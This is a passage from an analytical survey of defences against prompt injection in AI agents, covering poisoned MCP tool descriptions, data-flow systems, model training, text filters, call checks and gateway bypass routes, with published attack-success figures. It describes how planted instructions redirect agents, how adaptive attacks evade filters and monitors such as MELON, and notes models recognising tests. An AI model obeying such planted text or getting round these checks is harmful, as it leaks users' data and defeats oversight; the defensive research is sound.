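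Faramesh would receive a proposal to send the report to an unfamiliar address. If its policy defers such emails, a manager has a chance to notice the leak, but if the policy permits outside mail, Faramesh signs an approval for it. Against this attack, Faramesh does no better than a recipient rule in a gateway, although it can apply the same rule to a script.

The signed approval would be more useful against a server like postmark-mcp, which added a blind-copy recipient after the client had sent a legitimate call. The extra recipient changes the action, so the approval no longer matches. But the mail system that sends the message has to check the approval, because a malicious MCP server could ignore it.

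### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain security policies and that repeated approval requests tire them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still has trouble thinking through such policies.

One reply is that specialists can write sensible default policies for everyone else. Another is that a model can write the policy for each task, as in a system called Progent. Progent checks tool calls against fixed rules, but a model drafts those rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so an attacker can target that model.

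Narisetty and colleagues tested this weakness with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that they tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, which may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

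### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Some requests let outside content decide which actions an agent takes, as when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. Ma and colleagues found that these requests are the riskiest. Standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on them, compared with at most 63.9% on more precise requests.

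Progent and two similar systems kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. Two of the three did so partly by giving the agent read-only access on many open-ended tasks, which keeps it safe but prevents it from working through the to-do list.

Data-flow systems can recover some tasks by giving untrusted content limited influence over what happens. FIDES can let the agent choose from a short list of permitted actions after reading an email, LLMbda has an override, and CaMeL can ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the field is which tasks of this kind can be secured.

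### Harm through text alone

None of these systems prevents an attacker from corrupting what the agent writes. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email tells the quarantined model to leave the summary empty. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, so no rule blocks the message. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

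CaMeL does not aim to prevent this kind of harm. The usual defence of that choice, which is often true, is that a false sentence does less damage than a stolen file or a payment, and that a person can still question it. But people also act on what their assistants tell them. If a corrupted summary gives a false address for Dana, the user may ask the assistant to send the report there. The false address is then part of the user's own request, which these systems treat as trusted.

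## The case for relying on the model's own training

Some requests call for judgement that nobody can write as a rule in advance. If a user asks the office assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list, someone has to tell the ordinary chores from the items an outsider planted. Data-flow systems mostly restrict the agent or ask the user. A model can often decide for itself, because it has the request, the list and its own reasoning together.

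This is the main argument for model-internal alignment, which means training the model itself to follow the intentions of the people it works for and to refuse harmful or planted instructions.

A trained disposition also applies however the model acts, whether it makes a call through MCP, sends a message through A2A, or uses a script that contacts the mail system directly. A company that connects a new server doesn't have to write a policy to get whatever resistance the model already has.

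Training can also cover harms that action rules miss, such as an email that tells the assistant to leave its summary of the inbox empty. A model that treats that instruction as part of the email's content will write the summary anyway.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, object that companies that access a model through a closed interface can't use this approach themselves, because they can't retrain the model. That is true, but they can still choose a more resistant model if they can tell which models are more resistant.

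### How developers train for it

Early attempts relied on general preference training, in which people rate a model's answers, and on prompts that told the model to ignore suspicious text. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more specific approach, an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns.

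In their training examples, when a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks a translation assistant for a more formal tone, the right answer follows both. When the two conflict, the right answer is the one the model would have given if it had never read the lower-ranked instruction. OpenAI still uses the idea in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which gives tool outputs no authority by default.

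In StruQ (2024), Sizhe Chen and colleagues put the instruction and the data in separately marked parts of the prompt and removed any text from the data that imitated the markers. They then planted instructions in the data and trained the model to answer only the genuine request.

SecAlign, from several of the same researchers, added a wrong answer to each training example. For the office assistant, the prompt might contain the user's request to email a report to Dana and the report itself, with a planted instruction to send it to an outsider instead. The right answer sends the report to Dana, and the wrong one sends it to the outsider. Preference training makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

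Those methods mostly used single prompts and a fixed set of attacks. Since 2025 the large laboratories have moved to training on whole tasks, attacking the agent while it works. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker that learns by trial and error to find injections that work on OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI then trains the agent against those attacks.

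Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions inside emails, documents and tool results as information, not as commands it must obey. The constitution explains the reasons for most of its guidance, in the hope that the model will apply them to cases nobody listed. It is hard to tell how much of Claude's resistance to malicious instructions comes from these principles, since Anthropic also trains it on attacks.

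### What the laboratories report

Laboratories publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are from Anthropic's 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, The Decoder for the Gray Swan and browser tests, and Digital Applied (2026) for the adaptive coding test. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models from several developers. The tests differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

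| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Outside safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Same | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Same | Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Opus 4.8 | 15 | Unclear | 5.5% |
| Same | Opus 5 | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
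| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 2.09% |
| Same | Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding setting but gave way in most scenarios when clicking through web pages. A company that read only the coding result would badly overestimate how well the model resists attacks when it browses the web.

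Resistance improved quickly during the year. Opus 5's result on the Gray Swan test was less than half that of Opus 4.8, and there were no failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios. The agent could still fail in use. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, and it faced each one once, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures one time in 20. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random from a laboratory's scenarios.

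OpenAI makes a related point about its own alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One reason the card gives for caution is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

The next Opus model shows that progress can be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that with the production safeguards off, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions from one source, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5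 that developers need to handle.

Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, although it was better at resisting outsiders. A model's internal alignment evidently consists of several dispositions, and training can strengthen one while another weakens.

Smaller models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large gain in resisting such commands for Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This is useful because companies often give routine tool calls to a cheap model, which can still take actions such as sending an email if it follows a hidden command.

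TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a low failure rate for attacks made through the chat and a higher one for attacks that came through tools and outside content. MCP carries mostly material from tools and outside sources.

### Was it the model or a filter?

Several of these results don't show how much of the resistance came from training. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. In the rest of the statement, which ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes, Cherny said that attack success falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's alignment with injection detectors and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent. That claim is about the whole product, and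 a company that runs the same model inside its own agent may have only the model's alignment.

Outside testers have the same difficulty. Reco, a security vendor, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and found that the two earned nearly the same safety score in very different ways. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus usually pointed out the injected instruction and explained why it was declining. An empty response could come from the model or from a filter that cut it off, and the score is the same in both cases. An empty response still matters to the user, because the assistant hasn't sent Dana the report.

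### A test on live accounts

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested five models from outside the laboratories. They installed OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, on a real server and gave it working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks, with goals such as sending out protected information, changing security settings and transferring money. Some attacks hid the harmful step at the end of an ordinary checklist, and others included fake approval records for it. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers checked evidence such as sent mail and transaction records.

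The main test had no added defences. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on every model. These attacks make up a large part of some totals, so the last column below leaves them out. That column is calculated from the published totals, assuming one result per case.

| Model | All 169 attacks | The 154 attacks outside group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
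| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 22.7% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the difference between the columns is more lasting. Outside group chat, only three attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, while 35 did against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training seems to matter a lot when the attack arrives in an email or a file.

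It made no difference in group chat, probably in part because of the host, the software around the agent. The researchers point out that the host may pass a stranger's message to the model in a role meant for instructions. A model that has learned to rank the user above outside content will then rank the stranger as a user. Opus 5.5's weakness with pasted text looks similar, because the attacker's words arrive inside the user's own message. This training works only as well as the host labels messages, so the protocol's designers have a part to play even if the model does the judging.

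### Poisoned tool descriptions

The attack from the holiday server arrives in a tool description, which is a harder case than a tool result. A model can learn not to follow instructions in a web page, but some instructions in a tool description are legitimate because they tell the model how to use the tool.

The first large test of this was MCPTox, which Zhiqiang Wang and colleagues published in 2025. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added poisoned descriptions meant to make the agent misuse one of the legitimate tools, and ran more than 1,300 cases on 20 models. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. The highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%.

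More capable models were often easier to mislead. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack exploiting a model's skill at following instructions, which better models have more of. If this pattern held generally, it would be a serious problem for anyone relying on training, because each new model would be more vulnerable than the last.

Later results don't support such a strong conclusion. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both among the leading models of early 2026, but they finished at opposite ends of the LivePI results, so capability alone predicts little. It seems more likely that the 2025 models had learned to follow instructions before they got much training on whose instructions to follow.

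Poisoned tool descriptions nonetheless remained a weak spot in 2026. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested five recent models against six sets of fixed attacks, with no outside defence, as a baseline for their own product. On three sets that hide instructions in web pages and local content, at least 92.78% of attacks failed. On MCPTox, an average of only 62.10% failed. On another set of MCP attacks, 75.86% failed, as did 56.67% of attacks using malicious skill files, which, like tool descriptions, are meant to give an agent directions.

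The sets differ in more than where the attack is hidden. Two of the web-content sets, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, date from 2024, so developers have had time to train against attacks like theirs. Still, the pattern matches what Invariant Labs suspected in 2025, when its researchers found tool results harder to exploit than tool descriptions. An average over five models can't show whether the stronger ones did worse.

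### What happens after many attempts

Critics of this approach argue that even a very low failure rate isn't low enough, because an attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

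The argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, which can be checked against two of Anthropic's published results. One is the Opus 4.6 computer-use test in the table above. The other is Gray Swan's test of an older model, Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
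|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100 or more, probably because the one-attempt figure averages over easy and hard scenarios. Attackers break the easy ones early and spend their later attempts on the hard ones. This is somewhat reassuring for the laboratories, but 63% is still a poor result.

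By the same reasoning, if the odds in each scenario stay fixed, the attack success rate against Opus 5, which was 2.0% after 15 attempts, can't exceed about 13% after 100 attempts or 74% after 1,000, and it would probably be well below both. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. Some models have held up over longer runs. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt across 19 scenarios and still near zero after 100.

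An attacker can also try many targets once each. If each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and the attacker sends one to each of 100,000 assistants, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If every target runs the same model, the successes may well cluster, with one wording failing everywhere and another working on many assistants at once. Rules that differ from company to company don't fail together in this way.

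The laboratories largely accept the objection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025, as The Decoder notes, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The laboratories respond by putting other defences around the model, as Cherny's statement describes, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Outside safeguards helped Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test, but they only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

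A better reply is that the tests are harsher than most real attacks. Someone who emails the office assistant doesn't usually learn whether the injection worked, and 200 strange emails from one sender would attract attention. This is a fair point about email, but it is weaker when an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise in private before sending anything.

### The email to Dana

The assistant has all the information it needs to stop the holiday server's attack, including that the false rule about email comes from a tool for looking up public holidays. A well-trained model would ignore the rule and might warn the user about the server. Unlike a recipient rule in a gateway, this defense wouldn't delay mail to clients, and it would work even if the outsider's address were at an approved domain.

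But the rule is in a tool description, where the five models in the 2026 retest did poorly. The company can't find out beforehand whether its assistant will ignore this particular rule.

Opus 5.5 is much more likely to resist a planted instruction if it is in the report itself, since developers have trained against that kind of attack the longest. It becomes less likely to resist if the user copies the report's text into the chat and asks the model to send it on. Training doesn't help against a server like postmark-mcp, which altered emails after the model had proposed them.

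## Can a message check catch attacks built to evade it without blocking honest work?

Some attacks get past a model's training, so many companies add a filter that reads the model's incoming and outgoing messages. A filter's value depends on how many attacks it catches and on its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags.

Developers often report that their filters catch more than 90% of attacks in tests. Critics reply that these tests mostly use fixed sets of known attacks, while a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. They also argue that a message rarely shows whether a tool call serves the user.

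### What was behind one detection rate

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a filter they built for MCP. CASCADE checks text against rules and measures its similarity to known attacks and harmless examples. It can also send doubtful cases to a small language model for review. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, they mistakenly presented one component's results as those of the whole system. For the audit, they reran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them attacks, and published its decision on each one.

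With the reviewing model off, CASCADE flagged 94.77% of the attacks and 11.70% of the harmless texts. A flag meant that CASCADE either blocked the text or referred it to a person. It blocked only 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of all the texts it checked.

| What counts as a flag | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or referring to a person | 94.77% | 11.70% |
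| Blocking only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

A vendor could truthfully quote the 94.77% from the first row and the 1.51% from the second for the same run, but no buyer would get both results together. Neither figure shows that people would have to read two thirds of the traffic.

Even the 1.51% is weak evidence of how well CASCADE tells attacks from harmless text, because a single component blocked all 23 of the harmless texts that were stopped. That component was meant to check responses for leaked credentials, but the software ran it on the start of each input. One of the 23 texts was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

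With the reviewing model turned on, CASCADE referred fewer texts to people (38.6%). It blocked 1,492 texts that it would otherwise have referred, and 1,443 of those were attacks. But it blocked 4.73% of the harmless texts, and each review by the model took about 2.5 seconds.

The test data also made the filter look better than it was. In about two thirds of the records, the text followed one of five fixed introductions that imitated tool traffic. Four introductions appeared only with attacks and themselves contained suspicious wording, while the fifth appeared only with harmless texts. A rule that checked only the introduction would have caught 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, while CASCADE's stand-alone rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.05%.

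On the 1,255 distinct texts without an introduction, CASCADE flagged 85.84% of attacks and 21.13% of harmless texts. These are the paper's fairest estimates, but they may still be too favourable because the developers had no separate data for tuning the system.

These numbers describe one small system, but other defences also lack a common way to count false positives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other defences for MCP and found a usable false-positive rate for only three. One of them, MCPShield, refused between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the model running it.

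### Why filters flag harmless text

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied poisoned tool descriptions that contain no obvious malicious instruction. They made small changes to the descriptions of six office tools, such as suggesting that the model include extra information about the user. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with three defences: signed descriptions, a second model that vets descriptions, and fixed rules.

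| Defence | Attacks blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic MCP safeguards | 41.2% | 6.5% |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% |
| Second model | 63.6% | 18.8% |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% |

Every gain in blocking came with more false alarms. Signing added little, since many of these descriptions were bad from the start.

The paper also reports that task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4% with all three defences. But task success and the false-positive rate add up to 100% for every defence, so they look like one measurement reported twice. Another comparison in the paper gives the second model a false-positive rate of 28.2% at the same blocking rate, so the figures are best read as approximate.

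Jamshidi and colleagues also collected 420 tool descriptions from public examples and documentation and found that 24.5% contained the kind of wording they used in their attacks. They take this as evidence that the attacks are realistic. The overlap also helps explain the false alarms, since a filter strict enough to catch that wording would flag many ordinary tools.

Filters that read tool results have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues found that, when there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI, two classifiers trained to detect planted instructions, reduced the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. The filters removed harmless content that the agent needed. In Lim and colleagues' tests of SPILLWAY, a comparison agent with an injection detector completed 33.2% of tasks when nobody was attacking, while an agent with no defence completed 54.0%. The detector still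 let 6.0% of attacks succeed.

### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known test of published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the defence they target. It tested 12 defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters. Some were meant to stop instructions planted by outsiders, and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

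Two of the defences were prompts, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the same scenarios.

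Four of the 12 defences were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Real attackers would often have a harder job than these researchers, who could see the filter's verdict and confidence score and did not tightly limit their computing power. In the 2026 follow-up by Ma and colleagues, the attacking program was told only whether an attack had worked, not which defence it faced, and had six rounds to improve each attack. The first two columns below show Ma and colleagues' results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, and the last shows results from Nasr and colleagues. The test setups differed, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable.

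| Filter | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, six rounds | Adaptive, with the filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | Over 90% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Not tested |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attacks, but six rounds of revision were enough to get more than a quarter of attacks through.

Results also depend on the model behind the filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any filter tested that way would look excellent. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the same attacks succeed against the same model without the filter.

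Attack success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, but succeeded 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to outside content, such as a shared to-do list. In the second case, an attacker only needs to add a plausible item to the list, which doesn't have to look like an order to the model.

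Nasr and colleagues found much the same. Many of their successful attacks were not obviously harmful and did not openly tell the model to ignore the user. The detectors could not have caught them without raising far more false alarms, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which may well be most of what a company sees.

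### Checking the call instead of the text

Some defences rely less on the wording of a message and more on what the agent is about to do. ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, has the agent's model draft rules from the user's request before any tool runs. The rules list the websites, files and commands the task needs, and the user confirms them. ClawGuard then allows or blocks each tool call, or asks the user if the rules don't settle it.

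On MCPTox, the set of poisoned tool descriptions on which models had done poorly, ClawGuard lowered the attack success rate for all five models tested:

| Model | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.44% | 16.44% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.50% | 13.01% |
| Qwen3.5 | 38.13% | 10.27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.62% | 12.79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.59% | 0% |

The researchers measured this protection with every approval request refused. With those refusals, agents completed 87.4% as many ordinary tasks as they did without ClawGuard. The paper also reports 95.1% when the user could approve up to three actions per task. The security tests didn't measure how often a user would also approve an attacker's action, so the 95.1% shouldn't be paired with the attack rates above.

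Some of the attacks that still worked involved no suspicious call. In one, a malicious skill file told the agent to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them. The agent's calls stayed within the rules, but the review was worthless.

LivePI, by a different Zhao and colleagues, presents a defence that combines both approaches. One layer searches incoming text for known patterns, and another applies rules to each proposed call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks involving 899 tool calls, it sent eight calls to a person and blocked one, interrupting 1.00% of calls.

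That is a very good result, but the researchers had added seven rules aimed at the kinds of attack in their own test, and they warn against treating it as general protection. The 0% figure also counts calls sent to a person as stopped, which is accurate only if the person refuses them all. The low interruption rate may not hold elsewhere either, because the seven rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. A company with more sensitive systems would need more rules and would probably see more interruptions.

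SPILLWAY, the destination check that no standard attack got past, reduced useful work only slightly in its developers' tests. Across three small or older models, agents using it completed 52.2% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 54.0% for agents with no defence. Agents using two of the six other defences tested completed slightly more tasks than those using SPILLWAY, but 9.4% and 28.3% of attacks on them succeeded.

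Lim and colleagues also tested SPILLWAY by replaying attacks that other researchers had optimised against different defences. None of the 389 attacks designed to beat Progent succeeded, while 1.4% of those designed to beat DRIFT did. These are harder tests than a fixed template, but nobody had designed the attacks to beat SPILLWAY. Lim and colleagues say its judge and its rules for delegated tasks still need adaptive testing.

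The published results for ClawGuard and LivePI also come from fixed attacks. The evidence for these call checks therefore has the same gap that made text filters look so strong before 2025. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody yet knew whether checks on actions would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

Some message checks will probably do better than others. An attacker can describe a payment in many ways, but the money still has to go to an account the attacker controls. A rule that checks the account number returns the same result regardless of the surrounding text.

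Attackers can still evade a check that looks at calls. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same call again, MELON treats the call as caused by the tool's text. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of it, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. MELON relies on the model reacting to the planted text in a predictable way, and an attacker can change that reaction by changing the text.

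### An illustration: 1,000 false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls, 10 of them malicious. A filter catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the better published results.

- Malicious calls flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Legitimate calls flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The filter raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. Legitimate calls outnumber attacks by so much that even the filter's small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

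This effect is hard to see in most test sets because they contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic is likely to. Attacks made up 70% of CASCADE's test set, and about 95% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and 10 attacks in 100,000 calls, it would raise about 11,700 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

If the company blocks every flagged call, it stops 1,000 legitimate calls to prevent nine or ten attacks. This may be worthwhile for payments or deleting data, but probably not for reading calendars. The share of tasks affected is also higher than 1%, because a task usually needs several calls. In LivePI's ordinary workload, tasks averaged about seven calls, so the nine interrupted calls could have affected up to 7% of the tasks.

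If the company asks a person to approve each flagged call, and each decision takes a minute, the reviews take about 17 hours. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time, so people would soon click yes out of habit. The user who made the request is more likely than a security team to spot a bad call, because the user knows what they asked for. But that knowledge only helps if the approval dialog shows the recipient and the full content.

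If the company only logs the flags, the check blocks neither legitimate work nor attacks. The log is still useful where someone can undo the damage, for example by cancelling a stolen password, but nobody can take back a report that the assistant has already emailed to an outsider. The log can also reveal a pattern, such as 30 flags that all involve one new server.

To keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones, the filter would have to flag fewer than about one in 10,000 legitimate calls. Showing that it does would take a much larger test than those published. By a standard rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 independent legitimate calls. LivePI's test of ordinary work had 899 calls, and CASCADE's had 1,521 harmless texts.

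When attacks are more common, a larger share of the alarms are real. With 1,000 malicious calls among the 100,000, the same filter would raise 950 real alarms and 990 false ones, which a security team could handle. A filter that raises too many false alarms for everyday blocking may therefore be worth setting to block calls during a known attack.

Attackers who adapt to the filter reduce the share of attacks it catches, but not the number of false alarms. If the filter caught only half the malicious calls, the company would still have 1,000 false alarms but only five real ones.

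### Which checks have to recognise bad text

The main difference between these checks is whether an attacker can get past them by rewording the attack.

| Check | What it compares | Does rewording help the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, classifiers and models that vet text | The message with known or suspected attacks | Yes |
| A model that judges whether a call fits the request | The call with the user's words | Possibly, especially if the judge also reads the attacker's text |
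| Signed or hashed tool descriptions | The description with the approved version | No, but a description that was bad when approved still passes |
| Rules about tools, files or recipients | The call with a list | No, but an attacker can use anything on the list |
| Data-flow control | The source of the data with a policy | No, if the labels and the policy are right |

A gateway can run several of these checks, so where a check runs doesn't determine whether it depends on a message's wording. A recipient rule in a gateway ignores wording, but a judge just outside the company's mail system depends on wording if it reads the email for signs of manipulation.

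Some systems contain both kinds. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan and also asks a model whether text in a tool's result conflicts with the user's task. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. That is far below the rates for the text filters, probably because an attack that got past the model's check still had to fit the plan. On GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points.

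Checks that ignore wording can still raise false alarms, but these are often easier to fix. If a recipient rule blocks a legitimate email because the address isn't on the list, the company can add the address. When a classifier blocks an email because a sentence resembles an attack, there is often no single entry to correct, and loosening the threshold also lets more attacks through.

This suggests that the office assistant should use a rule about recipients to block emails. A text filter can scan the holiday server's tool description and, if it finds anything odd, log it or require approval for the next few emails, without stopping work by itself.

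## Can every action be made to pass through the check?

A recipient rule protects Dana's report only if the email goes through the program that applies the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the general principle, called complete mediation, in 1975. It requires every access to a protected object to go through the check that authorises it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the check.

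That condition is hard to meet even for someone who controls the whole operating system. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway built into the kernel, the core of an operating system. Its developer first claimed that all 123 paths went through the gateway, then withdrew the claim and disclosed six that didn't. A company that adds a gateway to software from dozens of suppliers has much less control.

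### Ways around a gateway

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The host starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it directly, so a network gateway can't inspect them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that such a server runs under the user's identity and has access to the user's files. A company can put a proxy in front of a local server, but someone has to install it on every machine. Nobody knows how many local servers there are. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 instances share a weakness in MCP's official developer kits, but only about 7,000 servers in that estimate were publicly accessible.

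Agents also act without using MCP, for example by running a command or a script. This may become more common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's guidance now suggests skills or command-line tools can often handle local tasks, with MCP used to reach remote services.

Older servers may follow rules that the standard has since replaced. MCP launched with no authorisation framework, and four later revisions changed the rules (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Some of these servers will never be updated because nobody maintains them.

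Finally, a product can come with a protection disabled. In October 2026 IBM disclosed that Langflow, a program for building agents, came with automatic login turned on. Anyone who could reach an affected installation could obtain an administrator's session without an account (Trent, 2026, *MCP as the New Attack Surface*).

A company can close some of these routes by restricting the agent's environment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places a gateway between agents and all tool servers and adds a network policy that can block connections that skip the gateway. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, intercepting system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or a connection. A fixed profile settles some requests before the system carries them out, and a language model judges the rest by whether the task needs them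 and whether they are safe. These checks cover scripts as well as MCP tools, but not what a remote server does after receiving a call.

Another option is to give the email server's credentials only to the gateway, so that the server rejects requests sent directly by a script. This works only if the server requires credentials, and many don't.

### How many servers let anyone in

In 2026, several groups estimated the share of MCP servers that were open. Their estimates range from under 10% to over 90%, mainly because they counted different things. Two of the scans checked for OAuth, the login standard MCP uses to let an application act on a user's behalf.

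| Source | Date | What the scan covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | April | Services that answered a scan of the public internet | 12,520 services reachable without authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | May | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% offered tools without authentication |
| Padilla | July | 414 remote servers, tested live | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Kraishan | August | Source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry | 9.57% flagged for unauthenticated exposure, about 6.83% after correction for false alarms |

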